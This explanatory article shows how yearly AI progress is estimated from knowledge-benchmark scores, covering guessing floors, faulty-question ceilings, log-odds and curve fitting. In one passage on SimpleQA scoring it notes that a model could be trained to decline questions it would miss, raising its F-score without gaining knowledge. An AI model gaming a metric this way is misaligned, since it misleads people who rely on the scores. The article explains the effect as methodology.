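# Estimating how fast AI systems improve each year on knowledge benchmarks

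## What do knowledge benchmarks measure?

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to measure how much AI systems know. Most of the questions resemble those on a university or professional exam, and a system's score is usually the share it answers correctly. The systems are mainly large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Because the questions stay the same, scores from 2020 and 2024 are in principle comparable, and researchers use the difference between them to estimate how fast AI improves.

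Estimating progress as a yearly rate lets people compare periods of different lengths, for example to check whether progress sped up after 2024. It also lets forecasters estimate roughly when systems will reach a threshold, such as matching human experts on a given exam. Companies and regulators that have to plan several years ahead need some estimate, even a poor one, of what systems will be able to do by then.

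### Five benchmarks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test known as MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. A typical question, from the professional medicine section, describes a man after surgery for thyroid cancer, lists his blood results, and asks which of four blood vessels the surgeons damaged. To test GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the researchers showed it up to five solved examples and then the new question. The model's answer was whichever letter from A to D it gave the highest probability.

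People without specialist training, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile test-taker's score where they could find one (about 87% for the medical exam) and made what they call an educated guess elsewhere. Claims that a system has passed "expert level" on MMLU therefore depend partly on these guesses.

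By early 2024 the leading models all scored between 86% and 87% on MMLU, which made it hard to tell them apart. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built a harder version with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. They removed 5,886 of the original questions because more than four of eight small models answered them correctly. They then added science and engineering problems from other collections, and used a language model to write extra wrong options until most questions had ten options. Many of the new questions require several steps of reasoning. When the researchers examined 120 wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning and 35% to missing subject knowledge, so scores on this benchmark depend to a large extent on reasoning as well as knowledge.

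GPQA ("Google-proof Q&A") aims at questions that a clever outsider cannot answer by searching. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), skilled and motivated non-experts got only 34% of them right. The benchmark directory LabIndex adds that these non-experts had unrestricted web access, and that people with or pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%. Researchers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 four-option questions with the strongest backing from the experts who checked them. Experts scored 81.3% on this subset, which probably overstates their accuracy a little, since the makers chose the questions partly by whether the experts had answered them correctly.

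*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), or HLE, is a test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The journal *Nature* published it in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover over a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest require an exact short answer, which a second language model compares with the official one. Around 14% include an image. Like MMLU-Pro, HLE came without a human score for the whole test. Phan and colleagues argue that high accuracy on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research independently.

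Of the five benchmarks, SimpleQA comes closest to testing plain recall. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,326 short questions from OpenAI with a single answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A language model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The usual summary is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The F-score rewards a system for declining to answer when it would have been wrong. A human annotator who had not helped to write the questions scored 94.4% on 1,000 of them.

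*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions on which sources conflict. On this version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions. It answered 19.2% of all the questions correctly, and 54.1% of those it attempted, for an F-score of 28.3. A chart can look considerably different depending on which of these numbers it uses.

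Scores are low at launch partly because benchmark makers select questions that existing models get wrong. The HLE team accepted an exact-answer question only if every model in its screening panel failed it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that HLE's low early scores are partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. SimpleQA's writers could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI responses was wrong. When a rate of improvement is measured from launch, some of the early rise probably comes from this selection.

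### The guessing floor

Questions on MMLU and GPQA Diamond have four options, so the guessing floor, the average score from random guessing, is 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, so they showed practically no knowledge.

The floor also inflates scores further up the scale. Suppose a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among *n* options on the rest. Its expected score is

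score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

On questions with four options, a system that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5% on average. By the same calculation, the 34.5% that untrained people scored on MMLU corresponds to knowing about 13% of the answers. The calculation is simplified, because people and models can often rule out one or two options without knowing the right one.

Adding answer options lowers the floor, which is the score expected from blind guessing. Wang and colleagues report that 83% of MMLU-Pro questions have ten options and that the average is 9.47, which implies a floor of about 11%. The floor for HLE is below 5% because fewer than a quarter of its questions are multiple choice. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when HLE launched, which is less than it might have scored by guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone. This is probably another selection effect, since contributors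 were submitting questions on which similar models had already chosen wrong options. SimpleQA has no answer options, so its floor is close to zero.

### The error ceiling

Some questions have a wrong official answer, or no single right one, so even a system that knew everything would lose marks on them. The error ceiling is the highest score one can expect given these faults. If a share *e* of the questions is faulty, and a perfect system happens to match the official answer on a share *c* of those, its expected score is (1 − *e*) + *e* × *c*.

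*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates *e* for MMLU. Fourteen human experts reviewed 5,700 questions, 100 drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects. For each question, an expert checked first whether the wording and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the official answer. They also checked the question's original source where they could find it. They found errors in more than 9% of the sample. After adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, the paper estimates that 6.49% of the questions in the full benchmark contain errors.

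The faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had one. The official answer to one of these questions recommends sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. When only the virology questions without faults were counted, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first.

With an error rate of 6.49%, a perfect system would score about 93.5% if it never matched a faulty official answer. If it matched a quarter of them, as it would by chance, it would score about 95%. Some faults are also harmless, such as when a question is badly worded but the intended answer is still clear. A score of 94% is therefore not a major concern. A much higher score is suspect because the system must be regularly reproducing wrong answers, and the most plausible explanation is that the questions were in its training data.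 Gema and colleagues saw hints of this in 2024, when some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in professional law and formal logic.

HLE has a larger problem, though its size is in dispute. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-search agent and human specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* links the errors to the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full.

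Phan and colleagues found lower figures in their own audits. Their reviewers disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of a sample of 200 questions, and on about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Much of the gap comes from how disagreements were counted. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let the question's contributor reply. When they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Reviewers may also disagree with a correct answer, since some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which an outsider cannot easily look up. If every disagreement is treated as an error, the overall figure of 15.4% implies a ceiling near 85%.

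A third group checked the entire test. *HLE-Verified* (2026) classes 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct and 689 as still uncertain, leaving 1,143 for revision. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. The models had not changed, so anyone who combined scores from the two versions into one series would mistake the effect of the corrections for progress in the models.

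GPQA Diamond looks cleaner, though there is less evidence. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. That would put the ceiling at 92%, or 94% with lucky guesses on the invalid questions, and the best scores in mid-2026 were already at that level. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions as possibly faulty, based on the pattern of many models' answers. Weak models answer these questions almost at random, while strong ones settle on the same plausible option that is marked wrong. This could happen because the official answer is wrong, but also because the question is valid and has a tempting wrong option.

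Wei and colleagues checked all 56 SimpleQA questions that their extra annotator had apparently got wrong. The automatic marker was mistaken in 15 cases and the annotator in 13. The other 28 had a real fault in the question or reference answer, which implies an error rate of about 3% for the benchmark.

### Frontier scores, odds and log-odds

Most estimates of progress follow the frontier score, the best score any system has reached by a given date. When MMLU appeared in September 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and UnifiedQA, a smaller question-answering model, scored 48.9%, so the frontier score was 48.9%. A model's score can depend on who runs the test. Google reported 86.4% on GPQA Diamond for its Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Epoch AI measured 84.8%, a difference well within the statistical error of a test this short.

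Analysts often convert scores into odds, the share correct divided by the share wrong. A score of 80% gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four right answers for each wrong one. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower scores have negative log-odds. The conversion matters most near the top of the scale. A nine-point gain from 50% to 59% raises the odds from 1 to about 1.4, while the same gain from 90% to 99% raises them from 9 to 99.

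The table gives launch scores and later high scores for the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score | Tools allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Sept 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | no | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| MMLU | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | not stated | Wang and colleagues |
| MMLU | early 2025 | several leading models | over 90% | not stated | Phan and colleagues |
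| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 72.6% | no | Wang and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | not stated | Epoch AI |
| GPQA Diamond | June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.1% | not stated | LabIndex |
| HLE, all questions | early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | no | Phan and colleagues |
| HLE, text-only | early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | no | Phan and colleagues |
| SimpleQA | late 2024 | o1-preview | F-score 44.8 | no | Wei and colleagues |
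| SimpleQA | Sept 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | F-score 55.1 | no | Haas and colleagues |

The MMLU-Pro and HLE scores date from the benchmarks' launches, so they don't indicate how well systems of late 2026 perform. The tools column matters a great deal for factual recall. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools such as web search score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, while the best score without tools was 55.6. The measured rate of improvement can also depend heavily on the dates chosen. On MMLU, the frontier rose by 37.5 points in the two and a half years to March 2023, but by only a few more in the nearly two years after that.

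## How is a yearly rate calculated from scores?

The simplest way to estimate a yearly rate is to divide the change between two scores by the number of years between them. Analysts can measure that change in several units, and each involves a different assumption about how progress continues. Two people can therefore start from the same pair of scores and reach very different conclusions about how fast AI is improving and what score to expect next.

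### Four units of change

In the formulas below, *s*₁ is the earlier score, *s*₂ is the later score, and *T* is the number of years between them. Both scores are written as fractions between 0 and 1.

Percentage points per year are the plain difference between the scores divided by the time:

100 × (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / *T*

A projection in percentage points per year is a straight line. The projected score takes as long to rise from 90% to 100% as from 40% to 50%, and it eventually exceeds 100%.

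The yearly growth factor treats the score like a bank balance that earns compound interest:

(*s*₂ / *s*₁)^(1/*T*)

A factor of 1.27 means the score grows by 27% of its current value each year. The projection gets steeper over time, so it passes 100% even sooner than the straight line does.

The yearly fall in the error rate starts from the share of wrong answers, 1 − *s*:

1 − [(1 − *s*₂) / (1 − *s*₁)]^(1/*T*)

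This calculation assumes that newer systems correct the same fraction of the remaining mistakes every year. If that fraction is half, an error rate of 40% falls to 20% after one year and 10% after two, and the score approaches 100% without reaching it.

The yearly change in log-odds is:

[ln(*s*₂ / (1 − *s*₂)) − ln(*s*₁ / (1 − *s*₁))] / *T*

A yearly change in log-odds is hard to picture, so it is usually easier to raise *e* to that number, which gives the factor by which the odds multiply each year. When a score is very low, the odds almost equal the score, so both grow by about the same factor. When a score is very high, halving the errors roughly doubles the odds, so the factor shows how quickly the errors are shrinking. Projecting a constant yearly change in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve of scores that stays between 0% and 100%.

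*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) uses this last unit for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It fits a line to 14 scores and estimates that the odds of solving a task have multiplied by about 5.8 a year since October 2024. The examples below use only two scores each.

### A worked example: MMLU

Kaliaperumal lists MMLU scores for three OpenAI models: 43.9% for GPT-3 in May 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 91.8% for o1 in December 2024. The first two scores are 34 months (2.83 years) apart and give a yearly rate in each unit. The third, from 1.75 years later, can be used to test how well each rate would have predicted o1's score.

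Between GPT-3 and GPT-4 the score rose by 42.5 points, or 15.0 points a year. It almost doubled, which works out to a factor of 1.27 a year. The error rate fell from 56.1% to 13.6%, a fall of about 39% a year. The odds rose from 0.78 to 6.35, so they multiplied by about 2.1 a year. (These figures also provide a check on the arithmetic. After a fall of 39%, 61% of the errors remain, and dividing 1.27 by 0.61 gives the odds factor of 2.1.)

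| Unit | Yearly rate, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Projected score, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +15.0 | 113% |
| Growth factor of the score | × 1.27 | 131% |
| Fall in the error rate | −39% | 94.3% |
| Log-odds | +0.74 (odds × 2.1) | 95.9% |
| Log-odds between a 25% floor and a 93.5% ceiling | +1.10 (odds × 3.0) | 92.4% |
| *Actual score of o1* | | *91.8%* |

A yearly rate expressed in points or as a growth factor gives impossible scores. Using the error rate or the log-odds avoids this, but the resulting scores are still too high. One likely reason is that both calculations use 0% and 100% as the ends of the scale. On MMLU, random guessing earns 25%, and faulty questions limit even a perfect system to around 93.5%.

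The last projection in the table allows for both limits. It replaces the ordinary odds with the distance above the floor divided by the distance below the ceiling:

adjusted odds = (*s* − floor) / (ceiling − *s*)

The adjusted odds are 18.9/49.6, or 0.38, for GPT-3 and 61.4/7.1, or 8.65, for GPT-4, so they grew by a factor of about 3.0 a year. After another 1.75 years at that rate, they would reach about 59, which corresponds to a score of 92.4%, only 0.6 points above o1's.

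This close match is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. With a ceiling of 93.5%, any projection that assumes some progress must fall between 86.4% and 93.5%, so even a poor one would be close. The ceiling also depends on an estimate of MMLU's error rate that Gema and colleagues published in 2024, which a forecaster in March 2023 would not have had. Raising the ceiling to 95%, which is about as plausible, moves the projection to 93.5%. The match is also not especially close when measured in adjusted odds, which multiplied by about 2.4 a year from GPT-4 to o1, compared with the 3.0 that the projection assumed.

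The method does worse on another score in the same list. Kaliaperumal gives 88.7% for GPT-4o in May 2024, while the adjusted projection for that month is 91.4%. The method therefore looks too optimistic when checked against GPT-4o, even though it does well against o1 seven months later. A single comparison can't settle which unit is best.

### How much the inputs matter

The inputs to the MMLU example are less reliable than they look in the formulas, partly because a model's score depends on how testers prompt it. Hendrycks and colleagues got 43.9% from GPT-3 when they showed it solved examples before each question, but only about 37.7% without them. Starting from the lower score raises the rate from 15.0 to 17.2 points a year, and the yearly odds factor from 2.1 to 2.3. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores both come from tests with five solved examples, but Kaliaperumal does not give a format for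 o1. As a reasoning model, o1 also writes a long chain of thought before it answers, whereas GPT-3 had to pick a letter immediately.

Such differences matter most when the gain is small. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), reports that varying the prompt changes MMLU scores by around 4% to 5%, compared with an estimated 2% for MMLU-Pro. If those are percentage points, the MMLU effect is nearly as large as the 5.4-point gain from GPT-4 to o1. Developers also sometimes choose a prompt that others don't use. For example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) notes that Google's reported MMLU score for Gemini Ultra relied on a chain-of-thought technique other developers had not applied.

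The choice of start date also makes the rate uncertain. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, but MMLU was not released until September. Counting from September shortens the period to two and a half years and raises the rate to 17.0 points a year. GPT-3 also did not hold the record on MMLU, since UnifiedQA had scored 48.9%. Counting from UnifiedQA's score in September 2020 happens to give 15.0 points a year again, because the smaller gain offsets the shorter period.

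Dividing the gain by *T* also divides any error in either score by *T*. A three-point mismatch between two tests adds one point a year to a rate measured over three years, but 12 points a year to one measured over three months. Rates from a few months of data are therefore unreliable unless the same group tested both systems in the same way.

### The same calculation for HLE

In a more recent example, o3-mini scored 13.4% on HLE's text-only questions in early 2025. If the frontier score on those questions is 61.4% in September 2026, the gain is 48 points in about 20 months.

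| Unit | MMLU, May 2020 to March 2023 | HLE (text-only), early 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points per year | 15 | 29 |
| Yearly growth factor of the score | 1.27 | 2.5 |
| Yearly fall in the error rate | 39% | 38% |
| Yearly growth factor of the odds | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Scores on HLE rose about twice as fast, in points per year, as scores on MMLU had earlier, but error rates on the two benchmarks fell at almost the same pace. The two measures differ because HLE scores started much lower. For example, a system that improves from 13% to 26% doubles its score but removes only 15% of its errors. The faster rise in points is therefore poor evidence that AI progress as a whole doubled in speed.

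The HLE figures are also approximate. If the first score dates from March 2025 rather than January, the rate becomes 32 points a year and the odds factor becomes 4.7. If every disagreement in the benchmark's own audit is an error, scores have a ceiling of 85%, which would raise the odds factor from 4.0 to about 4.9.

### One-year gains in the AI Index

The AI Index reports most gains in percentage points. Its 2025 edition highlighted one-year rises of 48.9 points on GPQA Diamond and 18.8 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that include images such as charts and diagrams. The headline figure in the 2026 edition is a 30-point gain on HLE. That edition also gives new top scores for MMMU and GPQA Diamond, from which readers can calculate the equivalent gains.

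| Benchmark | Top score, 2023 | Top score, 2024 | Gain | Top score, 2025 or early 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.4% | 78.2% | 18.8 points (odds × 2.5) | 88.2% | 10.0 points (odds × 2.1) |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 87.7% | 48.9 points (odds × 11) | 93.0% | 5.3 points (odds × 1.9) |
| HLE | – | 8.8% | – | 38.3% | 29.5 points (odds × 6.4) |

The later gains are rougher estimates than the earlier ones. For GPQA Diamond, the 2025 edition used the score that OpenAI reported for its o3 model, while the 2026 edition used data from Epoch AI. The benchmark also has only 198 questions, so scores in this range have a standard error of around two points, and a gain of 5.3 points is not much larger than the noise. The latest MMMU score dates from February 2026, so the MMMU gain covers about 13 months.

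These headline gains also reflect a selection effect, because scores on new tests tend to start in the range where they can rise fastest. Suppose the odds on every benchmark multiply by 2.1 in a year. A score of 10% would rise to 19%, 40% to 58%, and 90% to 95%. The same progress in log-odds produces a gain of 9, 18 or 5 points, depending on the starting score. Benchmark makers want questions that current systems mostly fail, so scores on a new test usually start in the lower or middle part of the scale. By the time they get close to the top, where they rise slowly, the headline gains come from a newer test.

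A benchmark's starting score affects its yearly gain more than its age does. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 38.8% on GPQA Diamond. By December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models had added 5.4 points on MMLU and 48.9 on GPQA Diamond. MMLU could not have risen by 48.9 points because GPT-4 was already only 13.6 points short of 100%. When MMLU-Pro launched in 2024, GPT-4o already scored 72.6% on it. The best score that Stanford HAI lists for early 2026 is 91.2%, a gain of roughly 11 points a year.

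The starting point explains only part of the gains. If the odds on GPQA Diamond had multiplied by 2.1 in 2024, the top score would have risen from 38.8% to about 57%, not to 87.7%. The arrival of reasoning models probably explains a large part of the other 30 points or so. Screening HLE's questions against existing models also contributed to its fast start.

Log-odds remove some of the distortion but create a problem near the ceiling. In the table, the odds on GPQA Diamond rose by a factor of 1.9 in the most recent year. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 94%, the same two scores give a factor of 6.8, because the later score, 93%, is only one point below the ceiling. That close to the ceiling, the result depends mostly on an uncertain estimate of how many questions are faulty.

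Stanford HAI's overview chart shows each score as a percentage of the human baseline. Experts scored about 81% on GPQA Diamond, so the 48.9-point gain becomes about 60 points on this scale. The score's growth factor stays the same because dividing both scores by the same number does not change their ratio.

### The scoring rule

A yearly rate also depends on what counts as a correct answer. This is easiest to see on a benchmark that marks the same answers in two ways. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues built one from 238 business-school cases in 18 disciplines for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). It tests analysis more than recall, but the point about scoring also applies to knowledge benchmarks.

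Each of its 615 questions asks for an open-ended answer, such as a valuation of a luxury carmaker or advice to a hospital's chief medical officer. The researchers turned the instructor's solution for each case into a checklist of equally weighted criteria, and a language model checked each answer against it. An answer earns the share of criteria it meets under partial credit, while the stricter rule counts it only if it meets all of them. The researchers tested four OpenAI models spanning roughly two years on the same questions, which avoids most of the problems with mismatched tests.

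| | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Total gain | 23.3 points | 34.4 points |
| Yearly growth factor of the score | 1.17 | 1.90 |
| Yearly fall in the error rate | 40% | 22% |
| Yearly growth factor of the odds | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Progress looks about one and a half times as fast under the stricter rule as under partial credit when measured in points, but almost twice as fast under partial credit when measured in error rates. The odds factors for the two rules differ less.

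The stricter rule can turn a moderate improvement into a much larger one. Suppose a checklist has five criteria, and a model meets each independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 64% to 87%, the chance of meeting all five rises from 11% to 50%. Real criteria are not independent, but the pattern is similar.

The scoring rule can change which skills seem to have improved most. Patel and colleagues found that partial-credit scores rose by 29.0 points on numerical questions and 20.8 on the rest. When only complete answers counted, scores rose by 30.4 points on numerical questions and 36.2 on the rest. An average over two years also hides a slowdown. Of the 23.3-point gain under partial credit, 16.8 points came with GPT-4.1, the first successor they tested, and only 2.3 came with the latest step, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

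The same issue arises with knowledge benchmarks that report more than one score. If Claude Opus 4 had attempted every question on SimpleQA Verified and got the same number right, its F-score would have been 19.2 instead of 28.3. A developer could therefore raise a model's F-score by about nine points by training it to decline questions it would get wrong, without teaching it any new facts.

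## Which curve fits the scores over time?

A rate calculated from two scores leaves out every system released between them, so analysts with a longer series usually fit a curve to all the scores. The curve also shows how far each score lies from the trend. The choice of curve matters a great deal, because curves that are nearly identical over past scores can give dates years apart for when systems will reach a higher score.

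### Fitting a curve step by step

The analyst first decides which systems to include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a study of how scores on different benchmarks rise together, includes scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. A straight line fitted to all the MMLU scores in this data rises by about 9 points a year. Because the data include small models such as Mistral 7B as well as the best systems of their day, the line describes a typical major release.

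To describe the frontier, Krakauer kept only the running maximum of the scores. A running maximum never falls, so a trend fitted to it can't slope downward. A score inflated by luck or leaked questions also remains the maximum until another model beats it. Thirty of Krakauer's models have an MMLU score, but the running maximum has only seven points, so most of the data is lost.

Each score then needs a date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research non-profit METR, uses the day the developer first announced the model. Using estimated training dates instead barely changed the results.

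The four MMLU scores that Kaliaperumal lists for OpenAI models make a small example. One can convert each score to log-odds and then fit a line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line.

| Model | Years after May 2020 | Score | Log-odds | Score on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 43.9% | −0.25 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2.83 | 86.4% | 1.85 | 81.9% |
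| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 88.7% | 2.06 | 89.9% |
| o1 | 4.58 | 91.8% | 2.42 | 92.6% |

The line rises by 0.58 a year, so the odds multiply by about 1.8 a year. Using only GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave a factor of 2.1, because GPT-4 scored well above the trend through all four models.

The last step is to state the uncertainty. The standard 95% interval for the slope is more informative than R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. Many papers report R², but almost any steadily rising series gives a high value. Here R² is 0.96, yet with only four points, the interval runs from a yearly odds factor of 1.3 to one of 2.5.

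Another common method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst refits the line thousands of times to random resamples of the data. Kwa and colleagues applied it to METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. They resampled their tasks and the models' attempts at them, and estimated that the horizon doubles every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the same trend, resampled the models instead, and notes that its bands therefore leave out uncertainty about the tasks. Neither approach accounts for the possibility that the assumed trend has the wrong shape.

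The slope of a trend is often better known than its level. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a sample of unusually easy tasks raises the estimates for all models, which moves the line up without changing its slope much. An unusually easy set of exam questions should have roughly the same effect, at least while scores are far below the maximum.

### Linear, logistic and Gompertz curves

Krakauer compared three curves on the running maximum of each benchmark. In the formulas below, *t* is time.

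Linear: *s*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*

Logistic: *s*(*t*) = *F* + (*L* − *F*) / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Gompertz: *s*(*t*) = *F* + (*L* − *F*) × e^(−e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

The logistic and Gompertz curves are both S-shaped and rise from a floor *F* to a ceiling *L*. The parameter *k* sets the speed, and *m* is the date of fastest growth, also called the inflection point. The logistic curve is symmetrical and grows fastest halfway between floor and ceiling. If the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds of a score on the logistic curve change by a constant amount each year. The Gompertz curve grows fastest earlier, about 37% of the way up, and then takes longer to level off.

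A curve with four parameters can bend closer to the data than a line with two, even if the extra bends only follow noise. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each parameter. For a least-squares fit to *n* points with *p* parameters, it is, apart from a constant,

AIC = *n* × ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*p*

where RSS is the sum of the squared misses. Lower values are better, and only differences between curves fitted to the same data mean anything. A lead of less than about two is usually too small to matter.

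The table shows Krakauer's results. GSM8K and MATH are mathematics tests, and HumanEval is a programming test.

| Benchmark | Points | AIC, linear | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | Ceiling of the best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 27.0 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 29.6 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 92% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 104% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 43.5 | 44.3 | 45.0 | none (linear) |
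| MATH | 9 | 36.0 | 43.5 | 44.8 | none (linear) |

On MMLU, the logistic curve beats the straight line by only 1.1, which is only weak evidence that it fits better. On GPQA Diamond, it beats the line by 12.9, a very large margin. If Krakauer's software used the usual formula, the logistic curve typically misses a GPQA Diamond score by under 2 points, and the line by about 5. The logistic and Gompertz curves fit almost equally well on both benchmarks.

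Even the GPQA result is less secure than it looks, because the plain AIC penalizes complicated curves too little when there are few points. With eight points, the standard small-sample correction adds 30 to the logistic curve's AIC and only 6 to the line's, which would put the line ahead by 11. The best reason to prefer an S-shaped curve is that the test has a maximum score, which we know without fitting anything.

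The MATH result is also strange because the logistic curve lost to the line by 7.5, when it should lose by at most 4, the penalty for its two extra parameters. A logistic curve with a very distant floor and ceiling is almost straight, so it should fit nearly as well as a line. The software probably limited the range of the parameters or stopped before it found the best fit, so the line's better score is weak evidence about how progress on MATH behaved.

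### Why a ceiling is hard to estimate

The fitted ceilings have a mixed record. The 94% for MMLU falls within the range of 93.5% to 95% that Gema and colleagues' review of faulty questions implies. The 104% for HumanEval is impossible. The 92% for GPQA Diamond looked plausible when Krakauer's data ended in December 2025, and it matched Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of the questions are invalid. But scores passed it within a year. LabIndex lists a score of 94.1% for June 2026, and OpenAI reported 96% for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

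A logistic curve's ceiling is hardest to estimate before growth has slowed, which is when an estimate would be most useful. The early part of the curve is almost exactly exponential, and its height depends on the combination of the ceiling and the inflection date, so doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection later by the right amount barely changes it.

For example, two logistic curves could both start at 2% and roughly double each year at first, but one could have a ceiling of 50% and the other 100%.

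| Years from start | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| 6 | 36% | 57% |

After three years the curves are 1.5 points apart, which is less than the difference a new prompt makes to scores on some benchmarks. After six years they are about 20 points apart. A forecaster with only the first few scores could not reliably tell which curve was right.

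For a knowledge benchmark, it is usually better to set the ceiling from a review of the questions and fit only the other parameters. The quality of the fit then depends on how accurate the review is. Estimates of the share of faulty questions in GPQA Diamond range from about 4% to 8%, and a score of 96% is hard to reconcile with the upper end.

Fitting a line to the log-odds of the scores assumes a ceiling of 100%, so the ceiling doesn't have to be estimated. But log-odds exaggerate small differences between scores near 100%, and least squares gives those differences full weight, so a few high scores can determine much of the slope.

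For example, Kaliaperumal fitted a line to the log-odds of 14 SWE-bench Verified scores, which gave the yearly odds factor of 5.8 and an R² of 0.78. Four of the models came out in July 2026 and scored between 93.4% and 97.0%. In log-odds, the 3.6-point gap between the lowest and highest of these four scores equals more than five months of progress at the fitted rate. The same gap around 50% would equal one month.

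These odds also grew very unevenly. They multiplied by about 3 a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 (49.0%) and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (76.8%). Over the next eight months, up to Claude Opus 5 (97.0%), they grew at an annual rate of 30 times. Models may really have improved faster in 2026, but the series also mixes scores from developers with scores from independent testers, who may run the benchmark differently. When scores are close to 100%, a difference of a few points between testing methods is enough to change the slope considerably.

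### Exponential curves through percentage scores

Some charts fit an exponential curve to benchmark scores, which assumes that scores grow by the same factor each year. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises four such charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, who used them as evidence that AI is improving exponentially.

The basic objection to such a curve is that it eventually passes 100%, the maximum on all four benchmarks. On the GPQA Diamond chart, the curve reached 100% by the end of 2025, and Mollick drew it as a flat line from there. The scores on that chart range from about 12% to 94%, so they include the upper part of the scale, where growth has to slow.

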